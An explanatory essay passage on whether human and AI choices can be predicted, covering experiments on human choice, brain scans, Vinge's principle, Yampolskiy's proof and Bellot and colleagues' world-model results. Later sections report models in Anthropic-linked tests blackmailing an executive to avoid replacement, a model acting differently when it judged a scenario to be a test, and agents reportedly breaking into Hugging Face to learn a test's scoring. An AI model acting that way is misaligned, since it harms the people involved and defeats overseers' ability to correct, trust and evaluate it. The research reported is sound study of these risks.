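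A forecaster can also predict a person's answer more accurately than that person's earlier answer does. Suppose a woman's answer to a yes-or-no question depends on her mood, and she says "yes" on 89% of days. Her answers on two separate days will match about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80), but a forecaster who always predicts "yes" will be right 89% of the time. Her earlier answer is less accurate because she may have given it on one of her unusual days.

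Consistency can make people look more predictable than they were. Someone with no opinion on a question might pick an answer almost at random, remember it, and repeat it two weeks later. Her two answers match, but nobody could have predicted the first one from her opinions.

Consistency is still a helpful benchmark because it shows how hard the task is. A forecaster who predicts 69% of people's answers correctly has done very well if those people repeat their own answers 70% of the time, but much less well if they always repeat them.

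### Models trained on millions of choices

A forecaster can also study many people instead of getting to know one. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues collected more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychological experiments, and described each experiment in ordinary language. They trained a language model, Centaur, on these records. It predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than psychologists' existing models did, most of which apply to only one kind of experiment.

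Some of the older models' errors were therefore avoidable. A psychologist who fitted the best older model to a gambling experiment might have treated all the variation it could not explain as noise. If Centaur predicts some of that variation, the older model had missed a pattern.

In "Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?" (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested how Centaur makes its predictions by removing the instructions from several experiments or replacing them with misleading ones. People given the misleading instructions would have behaved differently, but on some tasks Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the older models did. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur had learned statistical patterns in the data and did not always use the instructions.

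This criticism damages Centaur more as a theory of the mind than as a forecaster. If people tend to repeat a choice that has just been rewarded, a model can use that pattern without representing anything they want. Hume required only regularities of this kind. But the criticism does mean that Centaur's success is weak evidence about how far motives determine choices. The experiments also vary widely in how much deliberation they require, and Centaur has little information about each person, mainly the choices they have already made in the same experiment.

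### Asking the same question three times

People can change their minds in two weeks, but Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, reduced the interval to a few seconds. They asked 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles to choose between pairs of lotteries, each paying one of four amounts with equal probability. In one hard question, the first lottery paid 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens and the second paid 16, 16, 94 or 94. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar, and the computer randomly selected one of the students' choices for payment.

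In the first part of the experiment, the same questions came up several times without warning, with others in between, and 90% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once. In a later part, the experimenters told the students beforehand that they would ask each question three times in a row, and 71% still gave different answers to at least one question.

These percentages make the students seem more erratic than they were, because a single switch was enough to count. On easy questions, such as whether to take a certain 85 tokens or a lottery that paid 12, 14, 16 or 96, at most 6% switched. On each hard question, between a third and about half did. Suppose 45% switch on a hard question, giving one answer twice and the other once. A forecaster who knows each student's more frequent answer and always predicts it will be right about all three answers from the 55%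 who don't switch and two of the three from the rest, or 85% of all answers.

Economists usually attribute the random part of a random utility model to factors such as mood and attention, which seem unlikely to change much when a question is immediately repeated. Agranov and Ortoleva think most of the students varied their answers on purpose. Of those who switched when the questions came in a row, 79% said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. In the first part, the students could sometimes pay one token to have the computer choose between the two lotteries by coin toss, and 29% did this at least once.

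Someone who maximises expected utility would never pay for the coin. Its expected utility is halfway between those of the two lotteries, so it can't exceed the higher of the two, and the fee lowers it. But a student who isn't sure how cautious to be might want some of each. At most one of the three choices would count, so a student who took the first lottery twice and the second once gave herself a two-thirds chance of the first and a one-third chance of the second if the computer selected that question.

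If this explanation is correct, some of what looks like noise is a strategy, and a strategy may be easy to predict. Anyone who knew that a student had decided to answer "first, first, second" could predict all three answers. With the coin, a forecaster might be able to predict that she will pay for it, but not how it will land.

Economists still disagree about how common deliberate mixing is. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their results do not rule out a random utility model in which the random part changes with every question, even between immediate repetitions. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) found the same inconsistency and reported that neither task difficulty nor mental load could explain it. It was more common when the lotteries' most noticeable features, such as the chances of extreme results, favored different choices. But Adeney, who designed an experiment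 to separate the competing explanations, attributes most mixed choices to ordinary inconsistency and only a small proportion to a preference for mixing.

People also vary their answers when more is at stake. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked new participants one question three times with prizes ten times as large, half still changed their answers. Agranov and Ortoleva also describe a study by Nadja Dwenger and colleagues of students applying to German universities. The applicants had to submit several rankings at the same time, only one of which would count. A significant fraction submitted rankings that contradicted each other, even where they had no strategic reason to. This choice is the most like the doctor's of any in these experiments, because it helped determine where the applicants would live for years.

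Asking a student the same question three times in a row is probably as close as anyone can come to replaying a human choice, but by the third time she remembers her first two answers. If she is hedging, she may switch because of them. In a true replay she would remember neither, and might give the same answer every time.

### Signals in the brain

Hume's hidden causes might show up in a brain scan even if the person is unaware of them. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues looked for such causes. People in a scanner watched a stream of letters and pressed a button with their left or right index finger whenever they felt the urge. Afterwards they reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. A computer program learned to recognise the patterns of brain activity that came before left and right presses.

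The program found information in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, about which button people would press. This information was present seven seconds before they were aware of having decided. The true interval may be as long as ten seconds, because the scanner detects changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind the activity of the neurons. But *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, a review of such experiments, puts the accuracy of the predictions at only 55–60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

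In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, Bode, He and colleagues (2011) used a more powerful scanner to repeat the experiment on 12 students, and excluded one from the analysis. They again found predictive activity, and the patterns became more stable as the decision approached. They had selected students who decided spontaneously and who used neither button more than twice as often as the other. If a student had still pressed the left button twice as often as the right, a forecaster without a scanner could have been right about two-thirds of the time by always saying "left".

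Nobody in these experiments had a reason to prefer one button, so knowing their motives could not have helped a forecaster. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared arbitrary choices like these with ones that mattered. Its 18 participants first rated a number of charities, then saw them in pairs and pressed a left or right key. In some blocks, they were choosing which charity should receive $1,000. In others, both charities would get $500 whichever key they pressed.

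When the choice mattered, participants chose the charity they had rated higher 99% of the time if the two ratings were far apart, and 83% of the time if they were close. When the choice made no difference, their ratings predicted about half their key presses, no better than guessing. In the logistic model, the 99% and 83% rates correspond to gaps in value of about 4.6 and 1.6 times the scale of the noise. Participants could have been equally noisy in both cases if the gap in value was roughly three times as large for the pairs with ratings far apart.

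Maoz and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. They were looking for the readiness potential, a gradual change in voltage that often comes before a movement. In the 1980s the physiologist Benjamin Libet found that it began before people reported deciding to move, and some researchers concluded that our decisions are unconscious. It appeared clearly before the arbitrary key presses. Before the choices that mattered, it was either absent or much weaker. (The evidence that it was completely absent is only moderate, and 5 of the 18 participants still showed a significant downward trend in voltage.)

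Maoz and colleagues think that the readiness potential comes from random fluctuations in the brain, which build up until they cross a threshold and trigger a movement. The fluctuations determine which key people press when they have no reason to prefer either, but when the choice matters, it depends mostly on the values of the options. The mathematical model treats the fluctuations as random noise, though earlier events in the brain may cause every one of them.

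The 55–60% accuracy in the button experiments is therefore not a measure of how predictable people are. The participants' own ratings predicted important choices much better than brain scans predicted unimportant ones. Scans might also help to predict important choices, but we cannot infer that from experiments in which the choice did not matter.

### What the errors can decide

When two charities had similar ratings, participants chose the lower-rated one about 17% of the time. Hidden causes, objective chance, measurement error or any mixture of the three could explain this. Measurement error is possible because someone who rates two charities almost equally may put them in the wrong order.

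Researchers learn more when an error falls, because no forecaster can keep beating a limit set by objective chance. The interview-based simulations got 31% of the survey answers wrong, but later simulations got 27% and then 25% wrong, so the original 31% was not all impossible to predict. The true limit could still be 20%, 5% or zero.

Researchers can't reliably find the limit by adding information until the errors stop falling, because more of the same kind of information may help little even when a different kind would help more. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which could suggest that 70% was close to the limit. But accuracy rose to 73% with the participants' answers to other survey questions.

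Low error rates limit how large a role objective chance could play. When participants clearly preferred one charity, they chose it 99% of the time. If their choices were open, the chance of going against a clear preference was only about 1% on average. This result comes from 18 people choosing between charities. It leaves room for the freedom that Clarke and Reid believed in, since someone may have the power to act against a strong reason and hardly ever use it. It also fits Kane's view that choices are undetermined mainly when people are seriously torn. But it means that objective chance could cause many forecasting errors only where the options are close, as they may be for the doctor.

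## Whether AI systems with known goals can be predicted

Developers can write down the goal they want an AI system to pursue, and anyone with a copy of the software can put it in the same situation thousands of times. With a person, a forecaster usually has to guess at the motives and can't rerun the choice. If ignorance of motives were the only obstacle to forecasting, AI systems should be easy to predict.

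A system is goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming, as Dennett's method does, that it selects actions to bring about some outcome. Developers may be wrong about which outcome that is, because training can produce a system that pursues something slightly different from what they intended. Even when they are right, they may know what outcome the system will reach without knowing what it will do next.

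### Predicting the outcome but not the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a person with greatly increased intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that every writer who imagines a mind greater than their own has this problem.

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play at least as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted its exact moves without a machine's help. But as they made it stronger, they could be more confident that it would win.

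The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point about Kasparov in 2008. Suppose Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster, and a weak player tries to guess both men's moves. She can only guess the best move she can find, so her guess in a given position will be the same whoever is playing. Her belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only her forecast of who will win.

A weak chess player can predict that Deep Blue will win a game even if she predicts each of its moves badly. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and she gives each a probability of 5%, while another computer picks its moves at random using her probabilities. Her forecasts of the next move are the same for both computers, yet she should expect Deep Blue to win and the random computer to lose. She knows that Deep Blue picks moves because they help it to win, and her probabilities for single moves leave this out.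 When a move looks terrible to her, it probably is terrible if the random computer made it, but she has probably missed something if Deep Blue did.

Even when an agent is not intelligent, knowing its goal can let us predict the outcome but not the steps. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, we can predict the room's temperature next Tuesday, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. We can predict the temperature without knowing those conditions because the thermostat adjusts the heating to them.

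Knowing an agent's goal helps a forecaster predict the outcome only if the forecaster also knows that the agent can reach it. If Deep Blue plays an identical copy of itself, knowing that both computers are trying to win doesn't help anyone predict which will. People can predict the individual moves in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, because they can find the best move themselves.

Knowing an agent's goal also gives a forecaster very little information about how the agent will pursue it. In August 2026, for example, the research organisation METR reported that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked.

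### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offered a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its final goals. He defines a superintelligence as a system that is smarter than any person. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. The person can then make the same decisions.
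3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

The third step is doubtful. Suppose a schoolgirl has a copy of Deep Blue on a faster computer. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, she gives her copy the same position and reads its move. She can predict every move, and could play every move herself, but she is no better at chess than before. Yampolskiy could correctly reply that the girl and her computer together are as good at chess as Deep Blue, but he defined superintelligence by comparison with people, and a person with a copy of the superintelligence is not just a person. The proof therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions by their own reasoning.

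Running a copy of an AI system can show what the system will do, but not why. The copy needs exactly the same information as the original and has to finish first, which is harder to arrange for an agent that reads live web pages than for one that plays chess. If forecasters want to know whether an agent will do something dangerous, they also have to prevent the copy from doing it.

The proof starts from the assumption that the person can predict the superintelligence's decisions in general, so even if the proof holds, someone might still predict many of them. If a superintelligence wants to pass an arithmetic test, for example, it will presumably answer that two and two make four. Yampolskiy accepts that people may do better than guessing. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, add that the proof relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence and leaves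 room for imperfect forecasts that are precise enough to use. They ask how much predictability would be sufficient.

Yampolskiy also reviews what other writers think can be predicted. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics exclude some possibilities, however intelligent the agent is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that we might use economic theory to predict how several superintelligences would compete. He also thought that we could narrow down what a superintelligence would do by working out what its creators were likely to value. Most of these are predictions of broad results, such as Deep Blue winning.

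Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an agent will surprise us in proportion to how much more intelligent it is than we are. This may be roughly right for chess, but an agent can also surprise people who are more capable than it is. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital passage describing an AI system that is less competent than people overall but searches among options that people find hard to think about.

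He also mentions Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. It implies that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will ever produce a certain output. But a forecaster usually wants to know what one program will do in a limited time, and can often find out by running it.

### Two world models behind the same behaviour

Even an agent no cleverer than the forecaster can be hard to predict. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) considered a forecaster who knows exactly what an agent is trying to achieve but doesn't know its world model (its picture of what its actions would cause). The agent always does what it expects to work best, and its beliefs about the effects of its actions are accurate in the environment where the forecaster has watched it. Armstrong and Mindermann had argued that behaviour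 cannot show what an agent wants without further assumptions. Here the forecaster has to infer the agent's beliefs instead.

In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, and tries to make as many patients as possible recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can tell which type a patient is.

The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take another drug, which keeps their blood pressure at the higher of two levels. The table shows which treatments would work for each type of patient before this change, and which would work after it under two possible world models.

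| Type of patient | Blood pressure before the change | What works before the change | What works after it, by world model 1 | What works after it, by world model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | Low | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | Low | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | High | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| 5 | Low | Neither | B only | A only |
| Share who recover with A | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
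| Share who recover with B | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Before the change, B works for more patients, so the system prefers B whichever world model it has. After the change, it will still prefer B if it has world model 1 but switch to A if it has world model 2.

The two world models are the same for patients of types 1 and 4, who already had high blood pressure. They differ for the other three types because the system has never seen these patients with high blood pressure. A forecaster could watch it treat a million patients before the change and still not know which treatment it would prefer afterwards.

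In this example, world model 1 also describes the patients correctly. But a forecaster who knew this could still mispredict the system's choice, because that choice depends on what the system believes. The doctor's choice likewise depended on whether she believed her parent would come with her.

### When a forecaster can rule out an action

Bellot and colleagues call an agent "weakly predictable" if a forecaster can rule out at least one of its possible actions, and "strongly predictable" if the forecaster can rule out all but one. When the agent is choosing between only two treatments, the two definitions are equivalent.

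To rule out A, the forecaster has to show that B would look better in every world model that fits the system's past behaviour. Checking the model that is worst for B is enough. Types 2, 3 and 5 make up 60% of patients. In the worst case for B, after the change B would fail for all of these patients and A would work for all of them. B would then cure only the 40% who already had high blood pressure, while A would cure half of that group and everyone else, or 80% of patients. B could therefore do worse than A by 40 percentage points, so the forecaster can't rule out A. In the worst case for A, it would cure only 20% of patients and B would cure everyone. A could therefore do worse than B by 80 percentage points, so the forecaster can't rule out B either.

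In a case like this one, the forecaster can rule out A only if

B's lead among patients who already had high blood pressure > the share of patients who did not,

with both sides measured as fractions of all patients. In the example, B's lead is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and the share is 0.6, so the condition fails. Now suppose that 90% of patients had high blood pressure before the change, and that B still cured all of these and A half of them. B's lead would be 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, and only 0.1 of the patients would be unfamiliar. The forecaster could then be certain that the system would choose B. With these cure rates, the condition holds whenever more than two-thirds of patients had high blood pressure to begin with.

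Bellot and colleagues proved a general version of this condition and showed that it is exact. Whenever it fails for every action, the agent could have any of several world models that fit all its past behaviour but lead it to prefer different actions, so no analysis of that behaviour alone can determine which action it will prefer. Observing the agent in several environments can help, because fewer world models will fit everything it has done.

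In the hospital example, everyone knows exactly what the other drug does to blood pressure, but an agent may know only that something has changed. Suppose the system moves to another hospital and learns that blood pressure works differently in the patients there, but not how. Bellot and colleagues proved that a forecaster then cannot rule out any action, whatever the system has done in the past, because the system might believe in any change, including one that makes the treatment it has always preferred useless.

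More information about the new environment can make the agent predictable again. For example, the forecaster and the system might both learn how many of the new patients have high blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues give a condition under which such information is enough to rule out an action. They apply it to a hospital with older patients, 90% of whom have high blood pressure, compared with 40% of the patients the system learned from. The condition is not met there, but the system could still be predictable, because the condition is stricter than necessary.

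They also considered what happens if the forecaster's assumptions are only roughly true. Each number below is a lower limit on how much better the system might rate that treatment than the other. A forecaster could rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's number were above zero.

| What the forecaster assumes | B compared with A | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is known exactly and the system's beliefs about familiar patients are accurate | −0.40 | −0.80 |
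| Those beliefs may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The system has its own idea of recovery, which agrees at least 90% of the time when a patient recovers by the official measure | −0.64 | −0.82 |

If the forecaster knows nothing about how the system's idea of recovery relates to the official one, both numbers fall to −1, and past behaviour does not help.

These theorems are about certainty. A forecaster who cannot be certain may still have good reason to expect one action, because the theorems count every world model that fits the behaviour, however strange. In world model 2, high blood pressure makes A start working for patients of types 2 and 5, and stops B working for type 2. Someone who understood the treatments might think this very unlikely, and be 95% sure that the system would choose B.

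The forecaster can also ask the system what it expects, examine its internal calculations, or test it on a few patients who take the other drug. The uncertainty in the example comes entirely from the forecaster's ignorance, since the system's choice follows from its goal and its world model.

### One scenario, many runs

Bellot and colleagues' agents always choose what they expect to work best, but real language models may do different things in exactly the same situation. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, tested 16 models in scenarios set in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model managing a company's email read that an executive was having an affair and was going to replace the model that afternoon.

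The researchers ran this scenario 100 times with each of several models. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of the runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. If a forecaster had predicted that GPT-4.1 would resort to blackmail every time, one forecast in five would have been wrong, even though the model read the same words in every run. (Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates are not a guide to current systems.)

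Claude Opus 4's behaviour also depended on how it interpreted the scenario. In another version, the researchers told it to consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. Forecasts based on tests may therefore be wrong for models that can recognise when they are being tested.

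The models' behavior also depended on the options available to them. Francesca Gomez repeated the blackmail scenario with ten models in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025). On average, they blackmailed about 39% of the time, but only about 1% of the time when they could report their concerns through a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. A forecaster who knew only the model's goal and the threat to it would not have expected such a large difference.

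### Why replays of software can differ

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a score. The program turns these scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. With only two candidates, the chance of picking the higher-scoring one follows the same formula as the doctor's chance of moving in Luce's random utility model. The gap is now the difference between the two scores, and a setting called the temperature replaces the scale of the noise. The lower the temperature, the more often the program picks the higher-scoring token.

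We know where the random part of a program's choice comes from, whereas economists studying people have to guess. The program usually gets its random numbers from a formula that starts with a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. The choice of token is therefore random only to people who don't know the seed.

Small differences can quickly become large ones, because each token a model generates depends on the tokens before it. Suppose two runs have a 0.1% chance of picking different tokens at each step. Their first 1,000 tokens will all match only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Once they differ, each run continues from its own text, and they may end up doing quite different things.

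Replays can differ even at a temperature of zero, where the program always takes the token with the highest score, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. A different order of addition in a replay can therefore change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores has the higher one.

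The order may depend on how busy the computer is, because companies process many users' requests together and the number of requests can affect how the computer groups its additions. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a model 1,000 times, at a temperature of zero, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. The model then wrote that Feynman was born in Queens, New York, in 992 of them, and wrote "New York City" in the other eight. When the researchers changed the software so that the number of requests no longer affected the calculation, all 1,000 answers were identical.

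Nobody can do this experiment with the doctor. The model had seemed to answer the same question unpredictably, but the variation had a hidden cause, like the dust in the peasant's watch that Hume described, and it stopped when the engineers removed that cause. The experiment does not show that people's choices work the same way, because engineers design computers to give the same result from the same inputs, and nobody knows whether brains do.

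Exact replay also lets a developer predict a system without understanding its motives. If the developer knows the seed and has controlled the rounding, one run of the model shows what it will do in the next. For an agent that acts on the internet, the developer would also have to reproduce every web page and reply it received.

With different seeds, the developer can replay the same decision a thousand times, as van Inwagen imagined God doing with Alice. Buchak doubted that the proportion of replays ending in each option would settle if the choice were free. It does settle for a language model given the same text each time, because the program draws from the same probabilities in every run. A developer who doesn't know the next seed can therefore still find out the probability of each option.

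### Errors that vary from run to run

Knowing an agent's goal is less useful if its mistakes are different every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error in language models' answers is of this kind. They gave several models the same tasks at least 30 times, with a different seed each time. The tasks included science questions, repairs to software, and questions about how an AI system should behave, for example if someone wants to disconnect it. (On the science questions the researchers also varied the examples that came before the question, so these were not exact replays.)

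They divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how far its individual answers spread around that average. The researchers define the model's "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error.

For example, suppose a model writes a piece of software many times, and 70% of its attempts pass a certain check. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average score is 0.7. The bias is 0.3, so bias² is 0.09. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The total error is 0.30, and the error-incoherence is 0.21/0.30, or 70%.

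Hägele and colleagues found that models were more incoherent on questions they reasoned about for longer. Such questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared different runs on the same question. Runs with longer reasoning were again more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones. Larger models in one family were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest. The researchers concluded that when advanced AI systems fail at difficult tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

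This conclusion goes well beyond the measurements. In the software example, the error-incoherence always equals the share of attempts that pass the check. A model that passes 95% of the time, which most people would call reliable, therefore has an error-incoherence of 95%, while one that passes 5% of the time has only 5%. RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the researchers shift between their technical meaning of "incoherence" and the ordinary one.

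*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments leave the conclusion open. The comparison of runs on the same question also has a weakness, since a model may reason for longer *because* it has already gone wrong. The main tasks also had correct answers, and a model's mistakes on a science quiz may be weak evidence of whether it would pursue its own goal. Hägele and colleagues themselves expect bias to become the larger problem if developers train a capable model for the wrong objective.

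The researchers collected 320 answers to each science question from the model o4-mini and averaged them in groups. The variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, so groups of 16 had about a sixteenth of the variance of single answers, while the bias stayed the same. A model's average answer may therefore be easy to predict even when its next answer is not. But an agent that acts in the world often gets only one attempt, so it can do harm by sending one damaging email even if most of the emails it might have sent were harmless.

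### Forecasting rare behaviour from samples

Some behaviour is so rare that developers may never see it in testing. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving dangerous instructions each time it receives a certain kind of request. A test with 100 such requests will find nothing 99.9% of the time. If users then send a million of them, the model will give dangerous instructions about ten times. The developer could have been almost certain this would happen eventually, but could not have known which requests would cause it.

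But the developer first needs to know the probability. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the variation between runs to estimate such risks. A model that refuses a request once might comply in one run out of 1,000. The researchers call this chance the request's "elicitation probability". It is more informative than a single refusal because it shows how close the model came to complying.

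They then looked at how the highest elicitation probability in a sample rises as the sample grows, and found that its logarithm tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is 0.001 among 100 requests and 0.01 among 1,000. The logarithms (to base 10) are −3 and −2, so the second is two-thirds of the first. If the pattern continues, the logarithm will be about −1.33 for 10,000 requests and −0.89 for 100,000, which gives probabilities of 4.6% and 13%. The developer can therefore expect one of the 100,000 requests to work about one time in eight, without having seen any that works more than one time in a hundred.

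Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, but some were much further off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. No method could be perfect, because the highest probability depends partly on which requests users happen to send.

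The method also assumes that the test requests resemble those users will send later. If they do, a developer can estimate how often a model will misbehave without knowing why. If users send new kinds of requests, or the model gets new tools, the old samples may be a poor guide. The developer then has to work out how the model will interpret a situation it has never been in, which the forecaster could not do for the hospital's patients.
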